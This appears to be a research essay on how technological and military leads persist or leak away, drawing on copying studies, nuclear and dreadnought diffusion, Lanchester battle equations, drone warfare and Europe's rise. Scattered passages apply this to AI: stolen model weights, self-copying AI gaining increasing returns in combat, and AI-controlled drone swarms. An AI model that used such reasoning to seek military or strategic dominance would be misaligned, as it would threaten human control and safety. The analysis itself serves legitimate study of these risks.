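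A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in which copying cost about 65% as much as the original innovation, on average, and took about 70% as long. If the original took four years, a rival that began work on launch day would be 2.8 years behind, or 3.8 years if it first needed a year to learn the details. These delays are consistent with Mansfield's finding that competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

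Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from years of related work that its rivals lacked. A cognitive edge of this kind is itself a barrier to copying, at least for a while. Patents usually gave less protection, adding a median of 11% to the cost of copying. Firms thought that about half of their patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months.

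New methods spread through whole industries more slowly. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to start using an important new technique. Firms that started late then tended to switch faster.

### Battleships and bombs

States guard their weapons closely, which should make them harder to copy, but rivals also have stronger reasons to copy them. HMS *Dreadnought* joined the British fleet in December 1906, and its ten heavy guns and steam turbines made every older battleship look obsolete. The table shows when eight great powers put their first home-built dreadnoughts into service, and when eight countries first tested a nuclear weapon.

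| Order | First dreadnought | First nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain, 1906 | United States, 1945 |
| 2 | Germany, 1909 | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| 3 | United States, 1910 | Britain, 1952 |
| 4 | Japan, 1912 | France, 1960 |
| 5 | Austria-Hungary, 1912 | China, 1964 |
| 6 | Italy, 1913 | India, 1974 |
| 7 | France, 1913 | Pakistan, 1998 |
| 8 | Russia, 1914 | North Korea, 2006 |

The closest rival needed only three or four years in both cases. After that, dreadnoughts spread to the other great powers within eight years, while nuclear weapons took six decades to reach eight countries. (Israel almost certainly has them too, but has never acknowledged a test.)

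Not all of the followers were copying, since American and Japanese designers were already working on battleships with only heavy guns before *Dreadnought* was finished. Part of Britain's lead therefore came from building quickly. The new ship also reduced the value of Britain's many older battleships, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal start. Germany matched the design, but in 1914 Britain still had about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

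The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the adoption of a military innovation depends on money and on organisational change, such as new training, careers and ideas of what the force is for. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so money is the main obstacle. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, didn't adopt it. Carrier warfare requires both money and reorganisation. Britain had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet only Britain, the United States and Japan fought with carrier fleets in the Second World War.

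Horowitz argues that the first mover keeps its advantage longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive. Rivals can respond without copying, by finding a countermeasure or an ally. The Soviet Union, for example, relied on submarines and long-range missiles against American carriers. The time rivals take to adopt an innovation can therefore overstate how long a lead remains useful.

### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

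Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it has become much harder for a rising state to catch up cheaply by using what the leader has already discovered, because weapons are now far more complex. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that rising states can do this. The paper contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to *Dreadnought*, with China, which had struggled to match American stealth fighters despite modern communications and cyber espionage.

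Complexity makes copying harder partly because every component has to work. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis' reply to critics in The Diplomat, notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. This resembles Kremer's O-ring model, in which a small shortfall in reliability at each step destroys much of the product's value. China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth.

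*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), also in The Diplomat, says that export controls and intellectual property law may also have contributed to the delay by keeping China from getting technology it could otherwise have used. It adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a country can acquire a weapon it can't design. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes China's improved weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage. So copying did help, though it wasn't enough for the most advanced aircraft.

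The two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries and already built battleships, while China started much further behind. The atomic bomb was extremely complex for its time, yet the Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States did.

China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22. China has since built more than 200, compared with 187 operational F-22s, though outsiders can't reliably compare the two in combat. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did. Andrea and Mauro Gilli make a good case that copying became slower, but their case that it would fail is weaker.

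### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. Yet during that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, none of the bombs in the 1947 and 1948 stockpiles was assembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Until the end of 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. The bombers would have needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

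In 1949 the United States had an enormous lead in atomic weapons but a much smaller advantage in its ability to win a war. That May, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops would still have been able to overrun much of western Europe.

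President Truman was also unwilling to exploit the American atomic monopoly. Some Americans suggested attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had a bomb of its own. Truman instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, kept the bombs in civilian custody and supplied Berlin by air. We can't tell how much difference his restraint made, because the Harmon committee's conclusions imply that an attack might not have brought a quick victory.

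Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The historian David Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so espionage probably saved two or three years. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors themselves. The Americans badly overestimated their lead. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

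The American nuclear monopoly shows that even a very large technical lead can end before its holder turns it into overwhelming force, though it doesn't show that this always happens. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads, including hydrogen bombs, so a monopoly lasting until then would have been far more dangerous. If American industry had worked ten times as fast, it could have gone from two bombs to 170 in about five months. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether the Soviet Union would also have copied the bomb faster in that case.

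The United States kept a larger nuclear stockpile than the Soviet Union until the late 1970s, nearly 30 years after the first Soviet test ended its monopoly. In 1950 it had 299 warheads and the Soviet Union had about five. But the Soviet Union didn't need equal numbers to deter an attack, since a small arsenal that could survive one was enough. In contrast, a country that wants to match a rival's output of steel or software has to produce as much as the rival does.

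### What speeds copying and what slows it

These cases, and some others, suggest several ways in which a lead leaks away:

- **Seeing that something works.** The Soviet bomb project was small until Hiroshima proved that such a weapon was possible. Stalin then gave it top priority within weeks.
- **Spies and captured equipment.** Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings on Soviet territory in 1944. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy flew in 1947.
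- **Trade.** Brazil bought a dreadnought from a British shipyard and had it in service in January 1910, before Japan, France or Russia had one. In the late 1940s Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for the MiG-15 fighter.
- **People who move or talk.** Samuel Slater left England in 1789 and built cotton-spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, notes that engineers often can't find the know-how they need in publications, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors.

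Publication also helps rivals copy a lead. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that science takes 3.3 years to spread between firms and technology takes 4.8, judging by the most common delay before a citation. A leader can slow this spread by keeping its work secret. Mansfield found two products that competitors would have copied faster if the innovator had patented them, because a patent has to disclose how the invention works.

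The most durable obstacle to copying may be tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors saw military value in such knowledge because "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," a passage quoted in an article on the security website War on the Rocks.

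Copying a weapon takes a supply chain as well as knowledge. British scientists had helped to design the American bomb at Los Alamos, and some of them led Britain's own project after the war. Britain still tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, because it had to build reactors and a plutonium plant first. It also had less money than the Soviet Union and gave the project a lower priority.

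### When the technology is a file

Software removes some of these obstacles. A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who obtains the file has the finished system. Much of what the developers learned through practice is built into it. Carter's remark therefore doesn't apply to the model, although it may still apply to the developers' ability to build the next one. A thief who can only run the stolen model will fall behind again when the leader replaces it.

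A rival that steals the leader's best model also needs chips and electricity to run it. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, its AI is just as good, but it can run only a tenth as much of it. Comin and Mestieri's data show a similar gap between having a technology and using it widely. Even the internet, which took an average of only six years to reach the countries in their sample, was used about half as intensively in the average country as in the West.

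Newer data seem to contradict this, but their figures for 4G mobile networks count the people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the same method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of two years for 4G. They also estimate that developing economies use 4G about 35% more intensively than advanced economies do. The finding that use is now converging rests on three generations of mobile networks, all measured by coverage.

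The length of a lag also depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 37 years for electric cars because they count from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Most of those years passed before anyone had a competitive electric car to copy. The long historical averages therefore include time spent making an invention useful, so they are a poor guide to how long a working AI model would stay ahead of its closest imitators. Mansfield's firms and the first followers in the arms races are better comparisons, but their lags arose because human engineers had to build physical things.

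The older records are more relevant to what happens after the file arrives, when a company or army has to start using the new system and then reorganise its work around it. In the industries Mansfield studied, it generally took more than a decade just for all the major firms to start using a new technology. An organisation run largely by AI might adapt much faster, since it has fewer people to retrain. A leader can also keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the system. Customers can then use the technology but can't copy it directly, and they lose access if the leader cuts them off.

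## Battle equations and the battles used to test them

A leader that expects its rivals to catch up could go to war while it is still ahead. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how quickly two armies destroy each other. In one version, a small edge produces a lopsided victory. Military analysts still build simulations on these equations, and since the 1950s they have tested the equations against records of battles.

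### Aimed and unaimed fire

Suppose a green army has *G* soldiers, a red army has *R*, and each soldier puts *g* or *r* enemies out of action per day. With aimed fire, soldiers can see the enemy and pick a new target as soon as the last one falls. An army's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that *gG*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle, so only one army can reach zero. By this square law, the winner is the army with the greater fighting strength, which is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

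With unaimed fire, as when artillery shells a wood without seeing who is in it, a larger army also presents more targets:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gGR* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rRG*

Dividing one equation by the other now cancels *GR*, so *gG* − *rR* stays constant. Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness times numbers, which is the linear law. Lanchester thought this law also described ancient battles, where men fought one against one and the rest had to wait behind them.

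### What a 10% edge is worth

Suppose a green army and a red army each have 1,000 soldiers, and the green soldiers are 10% more effective. Under the square law, green's strength is 1.1 million and red's is 1 million. If *G* is the number of green soldiers left when the last red soldier falls, 1.1*G*² must equal the difference of 100,000, so *G* is about 302. Under the linear law, 1.1*G* must equal 100, so *G* is about 91.

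More green soldiers survive under the square law because of positive feedback. Each red soldier who falls stops shooting, so green's losses slow down. Green has 564 soldiers left when red is down to 500, and 316 when red is down to 100.

| Green's edge in effectiveness | Green survivors, square law | Green survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 218 | 48 |
| 10% | 302 | 91 |
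| 50% | 577 | 333 |

A battle to the finish is a winner-take-all contest, since even a 1% edge is enough to destroy the whole red army. A larger edge has diminishing returns, because quadrupling a small edge only doubles the number of the winner's survivors. Luck also matters, especially in smaller battles. If each hit is random, an army with a 10% edge wins a square-law battle of 1,000 against 1,000 about 97% of the time, but wins one of 100 against 100 only about 72% of the time.

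Victory doesn't necessarily make the winner stronger for the next battle. The 302 survivors could beat a fresh red army of at most 316. A general who wins this way can dominate only by replacing losses faster than the enemy does.

### Why numbers count twice

Doubling an army doubles its fire and also halves each soldier's chance of being hit, because the enemy's fire is spread over twice as many people. Doubling the soldiers' effectiveness only doubles their fire. An army half the size of its enemy therefore needs four times the effectiveness for a draw and, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out, more than four times to win.

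Under the square law, an army also gains by concentrating its forces. If 800 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger army wins with 600 left. But if the 800 can fight the enemy in two halves of 500, one after the other, they have about 625 left after the first fight and 374 after the second. To beat all 1,000 at once, they would have to be more than 56% more effective. Under the linear law, dividing the enemy makes no difference, and the 800 lose either way.

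So a cleverer but smaller actor gains little if its thinking only improves its soldiers' aim. It gains much more if it can choose when and where to fight, so that only part of the enemy can shoot back. MacKay's example is tanks that fire aimed shots from the edge of a wood while the enemy has to fire blindly. The square law may also not apply to a small, very effective force early in a battle, because it can always find a target while most of the enemy's soldiers can't.

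An actor that can copy itself gets increasing returns under the square law, since twice as many units are four times as strong. If an AI system has a fixed amount of computing power, so that running twice as many copies makes each one half as effective, its fighting strength still doubles. This assumes that each weapon is as hard to destroy as before and that every copy controls its own, so someone has to build more drones even though copying the program takes seconds.

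### Iwo Jima

The best evidence for the square law comes from the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, used daily figures for the American troops, 73,000 of whom landed in the first days of the battle. He had only a starting number for the Japanese defenders, 21,500, and assumed that almost none were left at the end.

Engel estimated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American 0.0106 Japanese. The defenders, who fought from caves and concrete positions, were about five times as effective. But the Americans had 3.4 times as many soldiers, and the equations square that ratio, giving them an advantage of about 11.6 that outweighed the defenders' fivefold one.

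Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, refitted the data by computer and found that the square law accounts for 99.4% of the variation in American troop numbers. When Stymfal estimated from the data how strongly each side's numbers affect losses, the values were very close to those in the square law.

The other laws also fit fairly well, though. The linear law accounts for 90% of the variation, and the logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, accounts for 94%. Troop numbers change smoothly over a battle, so many curves fit them well, and nobody has daily figures for the Japanese side. The choice of law also changes the estimate of the soldiers' quality. Under the linear law, the same records imply that the Japanese and American soldiers were almost equally effective.

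### The Ardennes and Kursk

In 1989 and 1996, researchers completed databases with daily figures for both sides in two larger battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943. With these data, analysts could use a more general equation, in which an army's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers raised to the power p, multiplied by its own numbers raised to the power q. Fighting strength is then effectiveness times numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This exponent is 2 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 0 for the logarithmic law.

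| Data | Enemy power | Own power | Power of numbers in fighting strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima (Stymfal) | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Ardennes, ten days (Bracken) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kursk, all combat units (Turkes) | 5.75 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Kursk, only units in action (Dinges) | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.12 |
| A range of battles (Hartley) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

In *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995), Bracken tried four versions of the model, got results between 0.6 and 1.6, and concluded that the linear law fits. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covers the whole campaign, adds air attacks, and finds that neither of Lanchester's laws fits.

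One reason for the disagreement is that very different exponents fit the data almost equally well. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fits either battle particularly well or consistently fits better than the others. The Kursk data also cover only 14 usable days, one of which includes exceptionally high Soviet losses from a huge tank battle at Prokhorovka.

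Lanchester equations fit the Battle of Kursk better when analysts leave out troops who weren't fighting. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, found that the linear law then accounts for 62% of the variation in daily losses, the logarithmic law for 54% and the square law for 29%. These figures can't be compared with those for Iwo Jima, because daily losses are much harder to predict than the number of troops remaining.

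Lucas and Dinges later divided Kursk into four phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that all three laws then accounted for about 80% of the variation in losses, but that guessing the phase's average loss for each day did just as well. The number of soldiers therefore added almost nothing once the analysts knew what kind of fighting was going on.

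Hartley and Helmbold's *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (1995) found that the American campaign from Inchon to Seoul in the Korean War also doesn't fit a square law with constant effectiveness. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests with the Ardennes and Kursk data, "They failed."

Analysts can improve the fit by making the equations more flexible. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) does this by allowing for tactics and for the time when the advantage shifts. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports errors below 0.5% for German losses at Kursk, where the ordinary square law is wrong by 7% in the early phase. Both papers fit equations to battles that were already over, which is much easier than predicting the next one.

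### Studies of many battles

A study of many battles is less likely to depend on one unusual day. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analysed 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. Her regression implies that an army with twice as many men as its enemy typically suffered about 1.5 times as many casualties. The square law predicts half as many if the soldiers on both sides were equally good.

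The larger army still lost a smaller proportion of its men. If the same relationship held throughout each engagement, fighting strength would be proportional to an army's size raised to a power of about 0.4. However, the ratio of army sizes explains only about 7% of the variation in the ratio of casualties, so this estimate is very rough. Fain reports that Daniel Willard got a similar result for battles between 1618 and 1905. The ratio of army sizes did not predict the winner well in either set of battles.

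Dean Hartley's estimate of 0.7, which MacKay reports, also comes from a range of battles. With a power of 0.7, an army half the size of its enemy needs only 1.6 times its enemy's effectiveness to draw, instead of four times. Doubling an army makes it only 1.6 times as strong, so an actor that copies itself gets diminishing returns. An army with a 10% edge in effectiveness still wins the battle of 1,000 against 1,000, but with only 33 survivors.

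If these lower exponents are right, a cleverer but smaller actor has a much better chance than the square law implies. They may be wrong, because the records don't show what would have happened if a commander had brought more troops to the same fight.

### Why the fits fall short of the square law

Commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, so large forces and heavy losses occur together even if the extra troops reduce the losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that this happens, but doubt that it explains the whole pattern at Kursk. Contrary to what the square law predicts, Soviet losses there were higher relative to German losses on days when the Soviet army had a larger numerical advantage.

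Adding soldiers may also not increase the amount of shooting. Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the amount of German small-arms ammunition used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers. The product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, much as the linear law would predict for bullets. But for most of the battle, the amount of ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that the two rise together.

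MacKay suspects that accurate records mostly come from battles made up of many small engagements, because nobody keeps good daily figures during the constant slaughter that the square law describes. An army that sends in its companies one at a time gains little from its size, because the enemy never faces all of them at once.

Soldiers' effectiveness also changes during a battle, though the equations treat it as constant. Stymfal calculated it for each day of the Battle of Iwo Jima and found that Japanese effectiveness varied widely and tended to fall.

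### Biddle's argument about methods

Fain concluded that analysts had paid too much attention to weapons and too little to tactics. The political scientist Stephen Biddle develops this into a theory in his 2004 book *Military Power*. By 1914, firepower was deadly enough to destroy a large force moving in the open. Armies responded with what he calls the modern system, in which small groups of soldiers use cover, spread out and advance while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Later weapons have mainly increased the distance at which armies can kill exposed troops.

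An army that doesn't use the modern system can't survive long enough for its numbers to matter. Better weapons make little difference against an army that hides well, but are devastating against one that doesn't. On this view, effectiveness depends on what both armies do, whereas in Lanchester's equations it is a fixed quality of the soldiers.

Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, describes three cases that Biddle chose because they seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology:

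- In March 1918, Germany broke through British lines in France after years of stalemate.
- In July 1944, British armoured divisions failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood.
- In 1991, the American-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq in Operation Desert Storm.

Biddle also used statistics on many wars and experiments with a combat simulation. According to the Ashbrook Center, his theory did better than its rivals in every test. A review of *Military Power* (2005) published by Cambridge University Press summarizes the theory more mildly, saying that methods matter as much as numbers and technology. Three selected battles can show that numbers and technology aren't always enough, but they can't show how much each factor usually contributes.

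Biddle's argument is encouraging for a clever actor, since methods are a product of thinking, but merely knowing the best tactics gives little advantage. Armies have known the principles of the modern system since the First World War, and many still can't carry them out, because this takes training and officers who can act without waiting for orders. An AI system might have a larger advantage if it could put the same skill into every drone it controlled.

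### Drones and the value of firing first

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that Lanchester's equations don't apply to much of the fighting in Ukraine. The equations assume a steady stream of bullets or shells, whereas drones arrive in separate attacks, like missiles. Davis therefore uses equations that the American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for missile battles between ships. In Hughes's equations, the number of ships lost is the number of missiles that get past the defences, divided by the number of hits needed to sink a ship.

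Suppose two fleets have ten ships each. Every ship fires three accurate missiles and can shoot down two, and two hits sink it. If both fleets fire at the same time, each faces 30 missiles, shoots down 20, and loses five ships to the ten that get through. If one fleet fired 10% more missiles, it would score 13 hits instead of ten, or 30% more, because the enemy could still shoot down only 20.

Firing first is worth far more. If one of two equal fleets finds the other and fires before the other can respond, it sinks five ships. The remaining five fire back 15 missiles, and the first fleet shoots them all down. Its second salvo sinks the rest, so it wins without losing a ship. A small advantage in finding the enemy could therefore decide a battle, though only if the defences are about this strong. If each ship could shoot down three missiles, neither fleet would do any damage.

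Davis concludes that armies should spread out while they are within range of enemy drones and come together only briefly to take or defend a position. Lanchester's case for concentration applies only once an army has suppressed the enemy's drones. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, soldiers in Ukraine are already spread thinly, typically with only 10 to 30 active infantry per square kilometre of the front at any moment. This fits Davis's argument, but soldiers would also spread out if drones merely made aimed fire more deadly.

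Cheap drones also make it easier to replace quality with quantity. Davis calculates that more than 130 small attack drones cost as much as one American Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, they would destroy 13 targets. In Davis's example, a human operator flies one drone at a time. Software could fly many more at once, and factory output would then limit how many could be used in a battle.

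Other researchers still use Lanchester's equations. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists the war in Ukraine among the conflicts they have been used to analyse. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), a simulated swarm of drones defends a valuable target against another swarm. The number of defenders needed is 21, 52 or 65, depending on how the model handles losses. The lowest figure comes from a version in which losses don't affect how the swarms move, so destroyed drones can keep driving attackers away. These results come only from simulation, but they show how a modelling choice could lead a planner to misjudge the force needed by a factor of about three.

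### Battles that stop early

Armies usually retreat or surrender long before they lose every soldier. If red gives up after losing 300 of its 1,000 soldiers to green, which has a 10% edge, green has 732 left under the square law and 727 under the linear law. The two laws differ greatly only near the end of a fight to the finish, which is another reason it is hard to tell them apart using battle records. A small edge also leads to a much less lopsided victory if the loser can escape.

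The equations represent terrain, supplies, surprise and morale only as part of a single number for effectiveness. They also model only losses, while wars are often about territory. The Hoover Institution notes that drones have been less useful for taking and holding ground than for hitting soldiers and vehicles.

The equations also start when the armies meet, so they leave out how each side got its soldiers. Clever leaders may gain more by persuading a third army to join them than by training the soldiers they already have. Historians may then describe the battle as a victory of a few over many, even though the winner had the larger army on the day.

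## Comparative history: small early advantages and Europe's dominance

Europe has about 8% of the world's land, but between 1492 and 1914 Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*. If Europeans were only slightly ahead in 1492, this would be the largest known case of a small advantage growing into dominance. Historians disagree about how small the advantage was and whether it had much to do with thinking.

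### How far ahead was Europe in 1500?

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, scored the technology of more than 100 present-day countries at three dates. For 1500 AD, they checked for 24 technologies, including steel, muskets, printing and ocean-going ships. A country scores 1 if people there used all of them and 0 if they used none.

| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | 1500 | Today (intensity of use, US = 1) |
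|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Indian subcontinent | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

In 1500, Western Europe led China by only 6 points out of 100 on a crude measure of technology. The measure counts adoption, not invention, so Europe gets full credit for gunpowder, a Chinese invention. Europe's lead over the Americas was enormous, since no country there scored above 26.

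The scores for 1500 also predict income in 2002. On their own, they account for 18% of the variation between countries. The figure rises to 50% if each country instead gets the scores of the places its people's ancestors came from, so that Australia, for example, inherits mostly British technology. On this measure, a country whose people's ancestors had every technology would be 26 times as rich as one whose people's ancestors had none, or 6 to 13 times as rich after allowing for geography.

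This does little to explain why Europe overtook China. By the same formula, a 6-point lead would make western Europe only about 20% richer than China, but in 2002 it was several times richer. Comin and colleagues don't try to explain the difference between Europe and China, which they consider minor next to the gap between the old Eurasian civilisations and most of the rest of the world.

They think early leads persist because old technology makes new technology cheaper to adopt. A country that already has steam engines and rails can combine them into a railway. But good institutions could also keep a country ahead for centuries. To rule this out, they compared different sectors within each country, such as transport and farming. A sector that was 10 points further ahead in 1500 is now 2.5 to 4 points further ahead. If the old and new scales are comparable, early leads lasted for 500 years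 but shrank instead of snowballing.

Neighbouring countries resemble each other, so 100 countries provide far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) shows how misleading this can be by generating pairs of unrelated random maps, on which nearby places had similar values, and testing whether one map predicted the other at 200 points. When the similarity extended over about a third of the map's width, nearly half of the pairs passed the usual test for a real relationship, when only 5% should have.

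Kelly then examined 27 published studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past, and found only about a quarter robust. The 27 didn't include the study by Comin and colleagues, but they did include the one that supplied its migration data. In about 35% of simulations, random noise predicted income better than that study's historical variable. Kelly tested only one main result from each paper and says he isn't trying to refute any of them. In a later version of the paper, Conley and Kelly (2024) still suspect that many of the strikingly strong results are spurious. The comparison of sectors is less vulnerable, because it removes anything that affects a whole country equally.

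In 2002, however, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that among former European colonies, the places that were most urban in 1500 tend to be poorer today. Their study, which passed Kelly's test, shows that an early lead can disappear or reverse after a conquest.

### Geography, coal, trade and ideas

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) starts with farming. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated before modern times, 13 came from Eurasia. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread over long distances without leaving the climate that suited them. More food supported more people, including smiths, scribes and soldiers. Diseases developed in crowded settlements, and the inhabitants gained some resistance to them. In Diamond's account, this positive feedback lasted thousands of years and began with useful species rather than cleverer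 people.

Diamond gives a much better explanation of why Eurasians conquered the Americas than of why Europeans overtook the Chinese. To explain the latter, he points to Europe's mountains and broken coastline, which kept it politically divided. After Portugal's king turned Columbus down, Spain's rulers eventually paid for his voyage. In China, a single court could end the great ocean voyages of the early 15th century.

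The historian Kenneth Pomeranz puts the decisive break much later. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argues that the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, was about as prosperous as England until the middle of the 18th century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England had coal close to its industries, while China's main deposits were far from the Delta. Britain also had access to cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Pomeranz calculates that replacing its American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

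On this account, Britain owed much of its lead to luck, and a difference in resources grew into one in industry. The main dispute is over when the gap opened. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta found in 2006 that silver wages in the Yangzi Delta were already far below those in north-western Europe before 1750. Cheaper food partly offset this, but a gap that opened before coal became important must have had another cause.

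Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in 2005 that trade across the Atlantic enriched merchants in England and the Netherlands, where rulers were already somewhat weaker than elsewhere. The merchants used their wealth to limit royal power further, which made property safer and investment more attractive. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled the trade and kept most of the political benefit. Their evidence is that cities grew faster after 1500 in countries that traded across the Atlantic, especially those with more limits on their rulers. There were only five such countries, though, so other differences between them could easily affect the result.

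The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers the explanation closest to a cognitive edge. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that European scholars between 1500 and 1700 came to believe that knowledge of nature should be useful and open to challenge. They wrote to each other across borders, and a thinker in trouble with one ruler could often move to another's territory. Technology then made further thinking easier. Comin and colleagues collect examples from Mokyr and other historians, including better lenses, which improved telescopes and microscopes, and steam engines, which helped physicists discover thermodynamics.

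Mokyr supports this with letters, books and the careers of inventors, which show that the ideas circulated but not how much growth they caused. If he is right, Europeans' advantage came from how they shared and tested ideas rather than from individual cleverness. Openness also made it hard for any one country to keep the advantage, because French and Dutch readers could use an English discovery.

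### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks Europeans dominated because they became better at war. According to a review in H-France, he doesn't think gunpowder alone explains this, since China, Japan and the Ottomans had early access to the same weapons. Scheidel (2017), also reviewing Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, adds that war was common almost everywhere, so frequent fighting can't fully explain Europe's dominance either.

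Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, describes western Europe's wars as a winner-take-all tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory or glory. Each ruler's chance of winning is their share of the total military effort, as in the proportional contest described at the beginning, with *k* = 1, except that the winner gets the whole prize. Rulers also learn by doing, so the more they spend on gunpowder weapons, the more improvements they find.

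Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs either ruler 1. In equilibrium each buys 25 units, for a total of 50. If weak tax systems double the cost for both, the total falls to 25 and they learn half as much. Now suppose one ruler still pays 1 per unit while the other pays 9. The stronger ruler wins 90% of the time, but total effort is only 10 units. In this model, a dominant ruler therefore learns less because fighting is hardly worthwhile for anyone else, and progress is fastest when rivals are evenly matched and can raise money cheaply.

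Hoffman uses this to explain why China fell behind. China was much larger than most of its neighbours and fought mainly against nomads, who had few towns to bombard and moved too fast for early guns. EH.net's review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, adds that China collected little tax, spent less on its navy and invested inconsistently in gunpowder weapons.

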